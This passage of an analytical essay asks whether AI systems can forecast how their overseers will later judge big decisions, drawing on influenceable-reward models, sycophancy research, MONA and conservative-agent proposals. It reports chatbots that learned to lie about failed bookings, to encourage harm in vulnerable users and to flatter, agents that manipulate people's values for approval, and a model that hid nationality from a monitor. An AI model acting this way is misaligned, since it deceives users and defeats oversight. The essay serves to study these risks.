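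Predicting the charge's effects was a separate task from predicting what people would think of it. Planners' traffic model forecast a 16% fall in traffic across the boundary, and the actual fall was 20%. Seeing the charge work does not fully explain why support rose. Eliasson found that by 2010 and 2011, beliefs about its benefits had fallen back to about their 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought it had no effect on congestion, the share in favour had more than tripled from its lowest point.

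He suggests, among other things, that people resist change in any direction, which would have made them less willing to introduce the charge before 2006 and less willing to abolish it afterwards. If this is right, support might also have risen for a bad charge that lasted long enough. An AI system could then predict approval quite accurately for many different actions, but the predictions would be of little use in identifying the best one.

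People also forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29% of those surveyed were supporters who said they had become more positive during the year. When researchers asked in 2007 about the same year, only 13% said they had become more positive. If people can forget within two years what they thought about a road charge, the overseer may not reliably remember at 145 what she feared at 45.

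### Reasons that nobody has found yet

Much of what will matter to the overseer in a century may be unknown to anyone today. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that such ignorance limits all long-range forecasts of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences what happens in human societies, and that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results. A society therefore cannot predict its later discoveries or the parts of its history that will depend on them.

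Around 1930, for example, manufacturers began to replace the poisonous gases in refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed very safe. In 1974 chemists showed that these could damage the ozone layer, and governments later agreed to phase them out. To predict in 1930 that governments would do this, and why, a forecaster would have had to make the chemists' discovery more than forty years early.

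An AI system might know things its overseer does not, and Popper's argument doesn't stop it from predicting that she will find them out. But if it already has a reason that would change her mind, it can tell her today, and she will then take it into account in her present judgment. It cannot tell her about reasons it has not found. Over a century, she would also learn from later AI systems, whose discoveries today's system cannot know.

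The best reply to Popper is that people can often predict a verdict without knowing the reasons for it. A clerk who has watched the same judge for twenty years may know, before the lawyers speak, that she will refuse bail. A forecaster could have used London's experience to predict the rise in support for Stockholm's congestion charge, even though Eliasson could not fully explain that rise afterwards with six surveys.

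This works when there are many similar cases and the verdicts continue to be reached in much the same way. The clerk's record would be less useful if Parliament rewrote the law on bail. Popper accepted that long-term forecasts are possible for systems that are isolated, unchanging and repetitive, such as the solar system, but he denied that modern society is one of them. He also warned against treating a trend as a law, since it can reverse when the conditions behind it change. GPT-4o made roughly this mistake when it predicted that American acceptance of same-sex relations would keep rising.

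The reply can also work without similar cases if almost any reason people might later discover would support the same conclusion. Someone in 1800 could have predicted that people would be glad to be rid of smallpox. She did not need to know about viruses, because it is hard to think of a discovery that would make people want the disease back.

When neither condition holds, a forecaster can still fall back on a rough average. Suppose people came to regret 10 of the last 50 technologies that transformed daily life. The system might then put the chance that people will regret halting ageing at 20%. But it would get a different figure if it counted only medical treatments, or only changes that nobody could reverse, and it can't tell which group is the right one because it has no ageless societies to observe.

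Halting ageing is partly like ending smallpox. The system could be fairly confident that the overseer will be glad at 145 that her knees don't hurt and that she can still remember her children's names. But whether she will think the world was right to halt ageing depends on much else, including how families, work and political power change when the same people stay in place. Some of the reasons that decide her view may come from discoveries nobody has made yet, and those reasons could count for or against halting ageing.

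## What happens when an AI maximises approval it can influence

Suppose the system could forecast perfectly what its overseer would say about every possible action, at 45, at 85 and at 145. It would still need a rule for choosing an action, and an obvious one is to pick the action she will approve of most. Because her approval depends partly on what the system does, it could win her approval either by giving her what she values or by changing her values to match what it gives her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically and compares eight rules that an AI system might follow.

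### A model in which people change

Researchers usually use a Markov decision process to describe an agent that acts step by step. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which gives each step a numerical score. The agent looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, called the horizon.

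This standard model has a single reward function, so it cannot represent someone who changes her mind. The dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. It has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in.
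- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that the world moves to state *s*′ and the person to θ′, if the system takes action *a* when they are in *s* and θ.
- R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the reward for that step by the values of a person in state θ. There is one such function for each θ.

Each of these reward functions can score any step, including steps that occur while the person is in a different cognitive state. The overseer's values at 45 can score what the system does when she is 145, and her values at 145 can score what it does today.

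Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which values count. If one policy is best by all the reward functions, it seems the natural choice.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. A video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. The rewards for a single step are:

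| | Show a video | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original values | −100 | 10 |
| By his values as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

The example is normatively ambiguous because the original Bob never wants the videos, even at times when he would believe them, while Bob as a conspiracy theorist always wants them, even at times when he would have stopped believing.

Suppose the system judges every step by the values Bob has at that moment. If it shows him a video at each of *H* steps, the first costs 100, because he still has his original values, and each of the others earns 100:

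−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200

Doing nothing earns 10*H* over *H* steps. Over two steps, the videos earn 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the system leaves Bob alone. Over three steps, the videos earn 100 and doing nothing earns 30, so the system chooses the videos, as it does over every longer horizon.

The result depends on whose values do the judging. Over ten steps the totals are:

| Values used | Always show a video | Always do nothing |
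|---|---|---|
| Bob's original values | −1,000 | 100 |
| His values at each moment | 800 | 100 |
| His values at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

If the AI uses Bob's final values, it favours the videos even over a single step. After watching one video, Bob rates it 100, whereas if the AI does nothing, he rates that 10.

His original values seem to protect him, but only because he started out disliking the videos. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would make the system show him the videos forever, and revive his interest if he lost it.

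Some of these rules resemble the way existing AI systems are trained. Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommender systems to maximise clicks over time is close to using people's values at each moment, since people click on what they want at the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to using final values, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Both comparisons are considerable simplifications.

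A lower rating from Bob's original self would not reliably stop the system from showing him the first video. If he had rated it −10,000, the system would have needed more than a hundred steps to make showing it worthwhile. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings to match, and the two could keep giving more extreme ratings indefinitely.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

Several of the eight rules use an inaction baseline, meaning what would happen, including to the person's values, if the system did nothing.

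| Objective | Whose values judge | Appeal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at each moment | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Influence: Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | Her values at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Influence, even over a single step |
| Initial reward | Her values at the start | The system seems to gain nothing by changing values it will ignore | Lock-in, and sometimes influence |
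| Natural-shifts reward | The values she would have had at each moment under the inaction baseline | She can go on changing in her own way | Influence in some cases, and no credit for helping her improve on her natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her values at each moment, but the system must leave their development as it would have been without it | Influence is ruled out | Often inaction |
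| Myopic reward | Her values now, looking only one step ahead | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to change anyone | Influence that pays off at once, and a less capable system |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | If some values are right, the system should use them | Someone has to pick them, and the system may still lead her away from them |
| ParetoUD | All the values she could come to have | No version of her does worse than under inaction | Often inaction |

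ParetoUD in effect gives every possible version of the person a veto over the AI's policy. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means the policy must be at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other policy beats on one reward function without doing worse on another.

ParetoUD can permit influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. As a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and as a teacher, teaching, but both future selves would agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. Under ParetoUD, the system may therefore encourage either career. But Bob's original self would object to the videos, so in his case the system should do nothing.

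The rules give different results when applied to the overseer's ratings of the treatment that halts ageing. Final reward favours release because at 85 she would rate it 9, whereas she would rate holding back 7 if she had grown old instead. Initial reward favours holding back, as does natural-shifts reward, which uses the values she would have if she grew old. ParetoUD also rules out release, because two of her three possible selves think it worse than doing nothing.

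Most of these rules favour caution, but the ones that do treat inaction as the safe option regardless of how good it is. Here, inaction means a world in which people continue to age and die. For some systems, it isn't clear what inaction would be. A recommender has to show its users something, and when Carroll and colleagues needed a baseline for one, they used ordinary news and admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary.

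### The unhappy poet and the problem of lock-in

An example adapted from Parfit shows why a system that ignores changes in someone's values can still cause them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He won't become one on his own, but an AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he will hate it and rate every further step of that life −10.

An assistant that maximises initial reward would turn Derek into a poet and keep him writing, because that is what he wanted at the start. One that maximises natural-shifts reward would do the same, since he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Neither assistant is trying to change his values, but the life he wants would change them.

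An assistant that maximises real-time reward leaves Derek alone, because that reward counts the misery he would feel as a poet. This doesn't protect Bob, and maximising initial reward protects only Bob. Maximising final reward protects neither of them. In Derek's case, the assistant oddly keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop, presumably so that he recovers his old ambition in time to look back on his years of poetry with approval.

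Maximising a person's initial reward can also lock in the values they started with. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot that learned what he values while he still endorsed some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, which he might otherwise have come to question. Developers could retrain it every month on his latest opinions, but the chatbot may already have shaped those opinions, and Charlie may sincerely ask for more of the same.

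Other writers use the term "value lock-in" for the possibility that advanced AI might hold whole societies to one set of values. Charlie's case is smaller, but a system that served everyone according to the values of a single year would have the same fault. A system that served an overseer from 1800 according to her original values might have kept defending laws that barred women from voting, even if she came to oppose them.

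### Longer and shorter horizons

Bob's system began to influence him once it planned three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general theorem about real-time reward. It covers cases where a person can have only two sets of values, one particular action permanently changes the first into the second, and every action has a certain outcome. If life after the change would earn more reward per step, judged by her new values, than the best life without it would earn, judged by her old ones, then a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem because he can change back, but much the same reasoning applies.

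Changing the overseer loses approval once, while the gain accumulates with every step. If the change loses 1,000 units of approval and then adds 1 a day, it makes up the loss after 1,000 days. The overseer's century contains about 36,500 days, so a gain of 1 a day would outweigh an initial loss of 36,000, however horrified she was at the time.

Real-time reward can even favour a change that both selves oppose. Suppose a person's original self rates inaction 5 and influence 0, while her changed self rates them 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction by the same margin. But over ten steps, doing nothing earns only 50. Influencing her at each of the first nine steps and stopping at the tenth earns

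0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185

because the changed self gives higher ratings to everything. Like Pettigrew's weighted sum of selves, this calculation assumes that both selves' numbers are on the same scale. If the changed self is simply a more generous marker, the system has influenced her for nothing.

A shorter horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. Clickbait gets a user's attention now but loses the website her trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead is the most likely to use it. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. But a system that plans further ahead might learn to increase its reward by making users addicted, which takes time.

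It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a recommender seems short-sighted because it picks one video at a time, choosing whichever it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If its developers repeatedly retrain it on the results, its predictions come to reflect what it will show later in the session. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with good enough predictions, it would eventually choose the same videos as a system that planned the whole session.

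### What a perfect forecast would repair

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives on a few small examples and judged that each could either cause undesirable influence or be too cautious to be useful. This does not prove that every possible objective fails. They also acknowledge that some of their verdicts are moral judgments that a reader could dispute.

They also make an argument that applies more widely. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she does not want to be nudged, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more nudges. Her ratings are exactly the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of videos. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might accept its nudging Diana. A rule that uses only these ratings can't do both, because it must treat the two cases the same way.

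This is a strong argument against trying to solve the problem with a formula for adding up ratings. It does not rule out a system that uses more information about the two cases, such as whether the videos are deceptive. People in the model also can't directly rate a change in their own values. Bob might be willing to have his mind changed by a good argument but not by a hundred videos in a row, and a richer model could include that preference.

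*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI systems inevitably help to form people's preferences, so designers should control how those preferences develop instead of treating them as fixed targets. The changes should be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. Those are sensible aims, but someone still has to decide when the reflection should take place, because once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he may reflect at length and still endorse everything that happened to him.

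In all these examples, the system already predicts perfectly how Bob would rate every step under either set of values and how each action would change him, so better prediction cannot be the whole solution.

Accurate forecasting would fix some problems. A system that could predict a reader's disappointment with a clickbait article could count it against showing her the headline. It could also predict that Derek would hate being a poet, and that every version of Taylor would be glad to stop dithering. In each of these cases the forecast supplies a missing fact, but it does not settle whether Bob's original values should outrank his later ones.

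A better forecast could make matters worse. Suppose the system in Bob's example wrongly predicts that his values never change. It expects every video to lower its reward by 100, so it never shows him one, and the mistake protects him. If its developers correct the mistake but leave the system maximising real-time reward, it will predict that Bob can learn to love the videos and may start showing them to him.

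### Training on users' approval

A system can raise its ratings by telling people what they already want to hear, without changing their deeper values. Researchers call this sycophancy and have studied it far more than lasting changes in users' values.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. A version that helped with bookings learned to claim it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. A version that talked to people about their problems learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved well with almost everyone else.

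In the setting most like Bob's, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic. Their vulnerable users were also easy to spot, because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The problem is still worth taking seriously because adding ordinary safety training did little to fix it, and using another AI model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

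Meta tried training a chatbot on approval from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicted whether someone would respond to a chatbot's message with a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot and tested them on randomly assigned users. All three were trained for helpfulness and safety, but they gave predicted hearts no weight, a little weight or more weight. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a little weight and by 28% with more. Users had given hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so even a 28% rise would bring the rate to about 1.3 per thousand.

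Predicted and actual rates of hearts had correlated closely (0.95) across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to earn hearts. But when the researchers trained the chatbot to maximise the prediction, its helpfulness score fell, though only slightly in the milder version, and its safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions. Its tone became bubblier, and when they optimised for the prediction too strongly, it began ending messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" The prediction model also gave some justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely send hearts when a chatbot refuses their request.

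Han and colleagues could forecast approval accurately and increase it, but a heart is a poor measure of a reply's quality. It is also an immediate reaction. The test compared how often people sent hearts, so it could not show whether using the chatbot changed what they valued.

The same difficulty arose with other signs of approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, describes models that predicted when users would give a thumbs-up or keep talking. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people tend to say thanks and good night, so the predictions favoured flattery. They also favoured long answers over useful questions. The developers did not train directly on these predictions and used them only as one of several scores for ranking possible replies.

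Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training of this kind makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. Let *p* be how often the model agrees before training, *d* the average extra reward for agreeing instead of correcting the user, and *β* the strength of the training. If the training is weak, the rate of agreement changes by roughly

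*β* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*

For example, if the model agrees 20% of the time, *β* is 0.5 and agreeing earns an extra 0.5, the rate rises by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, to about 24%. If the model almost never agrees with false beliefs before training, *p* is close to zero and weak training barely changes it. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards were often higher for agreement, and that the model's behaviour shifted as a result in every set-up they tried.

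Approval can produce sycophancy in this way, but much of the sycophancy in today's models may have come from elsewhere. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After learning to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after training on preferences. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

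Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) got a different result for OLMo 3, one of the same models, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked it factual questions, told it that its correct answers were wrong, and counted how often it gave in. It did so 12% of the time before the preference stage and 32% after. On a similar test, Yang and colleagues found a rise only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their simulated users pushed back up to four times, with increasingly elaborate arguments, so the model may have given in so often before the preference stage that the rate had less room to rise. Both teams found that the rate fell slightly for another model, Tülu 3.

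Neither study tested training on users' approval. OLMo 3 learned its preferences from pairs of answers written by other AI models. In about half the pairs, a large model's answer was simply labelled better than a small model's. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Blank and colleagues found no examples of giving in among the training data, but OLMo 3 still learned to do it. When they swapped the labels to favour the small model's answers, the rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. So a model can become sycophantic without being rewarded for pleasing anyone, and a chatbot's sycophancy alone doesn't show that its developers trained it on approval.

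Training a model to be pleasant can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained to sound warm had error rates 7.6 percentage points higher on plain questions and about 11 points higher when the user had stated a mistaken belief.

Some evidence suggests that sycophancy changes the people who receive it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophantic replies made people trust the AI more and made them less willing to act considerately towards others. If people then give higher ratings to the models they trust, developers who train on those ratings will make the models even more sycophantic. This is a mild version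 of what happens to Bob, although a change in someone's trust or intentions after a conversation need not be a lasting change in her values.

Models also differ in how they respond to people facing a big decision. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) had invented users tell six commercial models that they were going to quit their jobs to write, expand a shop or move abroad, all on very weak grounds. The would-be writer, for example, had 500 followers and earned about $75 a month from his essays. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' encouragement averaged 18.6 when users gave only the facts over several messages, and 31.5 when they also said how burnt out or lonely they were. The increase was significant for five of the models, while Claude Opus 4.8 became very slightly less encouraging. The study did not examine how the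 models had been trained, and because the users were invented, it could not measure whether people were later glad of their decisions.

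## What an AI could do when the overseer's later judgment cannot be forecast

An AI system that has a treatment for ageing must either use it or hold it back, even if nobody can predict what its overseer will think of an ageless world when she is 145. Holding it back isn't neutral, because that would shape her values too. She could end up approving of whichever choice the system made.

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to decide that do not depend, or seem not to depend, on predicting her later judgment.

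| Proposal | What the system does with the treatment | What someone still has to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the overseer | Releases it only if she agrees | Whatever she wants to know before answering |
| Defer when unsure | Leaves any unprecedented step to her | Which steps might end in disaster |
| Stay reversible | Starts with volunteers, or waits | What people could undo, and would still want to undo |
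| Use idealised judgment | Does what she would want if she knew more and had thought for longer | A judgment that she will never actually give |
| Judge how values change | Avoids changing people's minds in unacceptable ways | How each option would change them |
| Follow a role | Does only what people have agreed such a system may do | The ordinary effects of its actions |

### Asking, and approval in advance

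If the system asks the overseer and follows her answer, it acts on her present judgment and doesn't need to forecast her later one. It also gets her permission, which a forecast can't provide. A patient who signs a consent form permits the surgeon to operate, but her signature isn't evidence that she will be pleased with the result. Likewise, if the overseer said yes at 45, she would authorise the release, but her answer wouldn't show that she will endorse it at 145. She also can't consent for eight billion other people, so the system might have to ask parliaments or voters as well.

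The drawback is that people's answers may depend on fears they would soon lose. If Stockholm had acted on its residents' opinions in 2005, it would not have tried the congestion charge that two-thirds of them later supported.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have built a training method around approval in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent on one step at a time, instead of on its total reward over many steps, using

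reward for the step = immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. She must give it without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to her beforehand.

One of their experiments used invented loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application to remove nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. A model trained with advance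 approval did not learn to do this.

The researchers then replaced the advance approval with a kind of hindsight. A second, fixed model finished each task, and they rewarded the first model according to the result. The hidden signals came back, although they still optimized only one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. This is a reason to be wary of letting the overseer watch a simulated century before she rates the treatment. Basing the system's reward on what she sees would give it an incentive to find futures that look good to her, whether or not they are good.

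Requiring Bob's approval in advance would have protected him from the conspiracy videos, because his later enthusiasm for them would not have counted. But if Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when training began, he would have approved every video.

The method has a serious drawback here, because it can keep an agent from learning actions whose value people recognise only afterwards. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues admitted that an agent trained with their method could hardly have learned that move, because no human would have approved it beforehand. They also did not recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025, which they thought people could still monitor well enough in other ways.

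It also offers little protection against a single momentous act. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small to do unacceptable harm, but a worldwide release is one large step. When the overseer rates the proposal, the agent still has an incentive to make it look better than it is. The overseer also still has to forecast how the release would affect the future. This is difficult but familiar work if she judges that future by her present values. But if she tries to estimate how glad she will be at 145, she faces the same problem as Paul's prospective parent, with the added difficulty that she can't ask anyone who has already had the experience.

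### What the companies want their models to do about current wishes

The rules that AI companies publish for their models combine present wishes with some concern for later ones. *Claude's Constitution*, written by Askell and Carlsmith and published by Anthropic in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should attend to a person's request, the goals behind it, and her unstated standards. It should respect her right to make decisions within her own life, ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and give weight to her long-term wellbeing. It may let her rely on it in ways she "would endorse on reflection".

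That last test is a forecast, though a modest one. Someone who asks Claude for code probably would not mind, on reflection, that she had not learned to write it herself. Her values stay the same, so Claude can reasonably guess her answer.

The ageing case goes far beyond this, because halting ageing would affect everyone and not just one user. Askell and Carlsmith do not want Claude to take actions that could do severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks it to. They also want Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. Claude would therefore not be entitled to get round the people telling it to stop, even if it confidently predicted that people would be grateful later. But they don't treat doing nothing as automatically safe. They hope that Claude might help to defeat ancient diseases, and they think excessive caution has real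 downsides.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its rules for how its models behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should now use past conversations and other context as evidence of what people want, and should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

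Inferring a user's wishes from context is a form of predicted approval, but the prediction is about what she wants now. An agent that books a hotel near the station because its user always travels by train is guessing at a present preference, and she can correct the guess before she travels. In an earlier explanation, OpenAI pairs this freedom to fill in details with careful control of real-world side effects.

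Neither company's approach makes the ageing case easy. Human agency, for instance, could count in favour of the treatment, since people who live longer can do more, or against releasing it in a way that nobody can escape. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

### Leaving unprecedented steps to a mentor

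The agent that can hand decisions to a human-like mentor is also cautious about anything new. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter give it many models of how the world might work, each with a probability. The agent selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold called β. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

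To see how β matters, imagine an agent with three models of what the ageing treatment would do, and plans that score from 0 to 1:

| | Probability | Release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 37% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 3% | 0 | 0.3 |

If β is 95%, models A and B are enough, because together they cover 97%. The worst score is then 0.8 for releasing the treatment and 0.4 for waiting, so the agent releases it. If β is 99%, the agent also has to include model C. Release could now score 0, so the agent waits. If every plan could score 0, the agent hands the decision to its mentor.

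Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an unprecedented event, unless the mentor chooses the action that causes it. For any event that has not yet happened, there is a model that matches the real world until the event occurs, after which reward is zero forever. Past experience cannot make this model less likely relative to the true one, because both have made the same predictions so far. As long as the agent still considers this model, its worst-case estimate of the reward from causing the event is zero.

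Their proof doesn't require anyone to describe the event in advance, which is its great attraction. It covers disasters that nobody has thought of, provided the agent's models are rich enough to represent them. But it may demand extreme pessimism. If *w* is the probability that the agent first gives to the disaster model, the chance that the guarantee fails is at most

(1 − β) / *w*

If *w* is one in a million, β must be above 99.999999% to keep that chance below 1%. The agent is also a mathematical ideal that nobody could run in a complicated world.

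This AI would let its mentor decide whether to release the treatment, because nobody has halted ageing before, so it does not need to forecast what she will say at 145. But it would also have left the eradication of smallpox to her, because novelty alone triggers its caution. It also consults her less often as it learns, and the chance that it asks eventually approaches zero. If she has not chosen to halt ageing by then, that will probably never happen, and generations of people will go on developing the values of people who expect to die.

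The agent in the paper predicts what the mentor would do, but it uses those predictions only to decide whether asking her is worthwhile. When it asks, she chooses, and the agent uses her choice to correct its picture of her. If a designer replaced the mentor with a prediction of her answer, the agent would have none of her actual choices to learn from.

When she sees the actual plan, she might also ask what will happen to prisoners serving life sentences and find that nobody has an answer. A prediction built from her past decisions would probably miss this, because nobody has ever asked her to decide anything similar. Treating the prediction as her choice would also undermine the mathematical guarantee, which allows unprecedented events only when the mentor chooses them. The agent could then authorise its own most dangerous actions in the situations where its predictions of her are least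 reliable.

Asking the real mentor doesn't make the later judgment easier to forecast. She chooses by her present values and may choose badly. But she can refuse, take advice or demand more time, and other people can hold her responsible for the choice.

### Trials, small groups and delay

She might well demand a trial. Ullmann-Margalit recommended breaking a big decision into smaller, reversible steps, and the treatment seems to allow this. The system could offer it to 10,000 volunteers, wait ten years and see what they think.

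Such a trial would reveal side effects and show whether people in their fifties with the bodies of forty-five-year-olds become bored, take more risks or end their marriages. It would not show what happens when bosses never retire, because the volunteers' bosses would still be ageing. An island of 50,000 people who all took the treatment would come closer, but its politics would still depend on a world where everyone else grew old, and no ten-year trial can show what people think after a hundred years.

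The trial would also change the volunteers' values. Someone who hasn't aged for ten years may find the idea of ageing again unbearable. If the volunteers voted on whether to continue, the result would be hard to interpret, because they might have discovered something about an ageless life or become attached to it. The organisers could learn more by asking some of them to stop the treatment for two years, if stopping only let ageing resume. This would apply Elster's test for telling adjustment from learning. Stockholm's voters could make a similar comparison because they had lived with and without the congestion charge.

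The people who decide about a wider release could also stay outside the trial and listen to volunteers who were glad, volunteers who had dropped out, and similar people who had never had the treatment. Their own values would change less than the volunteers' values, but they would be judging a life they knew only from other people's accounts, as Paul's prospective parent does. No trial can give a person full experience of the new life and also leave her with the values of someone who has never lived it.

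Delay has a price as well. Suppose that by the overseer's present values, releasing the treatment is worth 100 if it turns out well and −200 if it turns out badly, and that the chance of its turning out well is 80%. Releasing it at once is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40

A trial that was certain to reveal the truth would let her release it only if it was going to turn out well, which is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, minus the cost of waiting. She should therefore hold the trial if waiting costs less than 40. If the trial has only an even chance of revealing the truth, and otherwise teaches her nothing, it is worth

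0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60

minus the cost of waiting, and she should hold it only if waiting costs less than 20. The more her eventual verdict depends on things that no small trial can show, the weaker the case for the trial becomes.

Waiting could do enormous harm. Around 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases that become common with age, so if a treatment worked, a ten-year trial would delay it too long for hundreds of millions of people. Holding the treatment back lets humanity decide later whether to use it, but everyone who dies in the meantime loses that choice.

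The system can keep its actions reversible without forecasting the final verdict, but it still has to predict which changes people could undo, and physical reversibility isn't enough. Anyone could stop showing Bob conspiracy videos at any time, but once he believes them, he will not want anyone to stop. A worldwide release of the treatment might have a similar effect. People could all give it up in 2126, but it is hard to imagine that they would.

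### What she would want if she knew more

Perhaps the system should consult an improved version of the overseer, rather than the overseer as she is today or as she will be in 2126. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed in 2004 that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this means what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. In one of his examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would serve his wish better than giving him the box he asked for.

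This proposal has an advantage over maximising later approval because the extrapolation starts from people as they are before the AI acts, so the AI gains nothing by changing the real Fred. It would also correct plain mistakes. If the overseer opposes the treatment because she mistakenly thinks it would leave people frail and confused for centuries, her objection should not count for much.

But the system could tell her that she is mistaken, just as it could tell Fred where the diamond is. Idealised judgment adds something only when telling her would not be enough because she would need long reflection or new experience to understand, and the proposal is weakest in those cases.

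The philosophers David Sobel, in 1994, and Connie Rosati, in 1995, attacked a similar theory, that what is good for a person is whatever she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Sobel pointed out that being fully informed about different lives would include knowing what it is like to live them, and that nobody can hold all this knowledge at once. His example was an Amish woman who doesn't know what other lives are open to her. Someone who remembers many other lives cannot learn what hers is like, because not knowing about them is part of it. Rosati argued that gathering so much experience would change a person deeply, so it is unclear why the resulting person's wishes should have authority over the original person.

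In Paul's terms, becoming fully informed is itself a transformative experience. The idealised overseer would have to know what it is like to live for a century without ageing, and also what it is like to grow old alongside her friends and accept it. Some of that acceptance may come from having no alternative. If she remembers her ageless century, she can't fully know what it is like to accept ageing without ever having had the chance to avoid it. Letting her think for longer is not neutral either, because if she reflects for a thousand years, by her own experience of time, she will have lived for a thousand years without dying of old age.

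One reply is that the idealised self only has to give advice. In the philosopher Peter Railton's version of the theory, what counts is what the idealised self would want her ordinary self to want, not what she would want for herself. She therefore wouldn't recommend pleasures that only a genius could enjoy. But an adviser with such different values may still be the wrong one to listen to.

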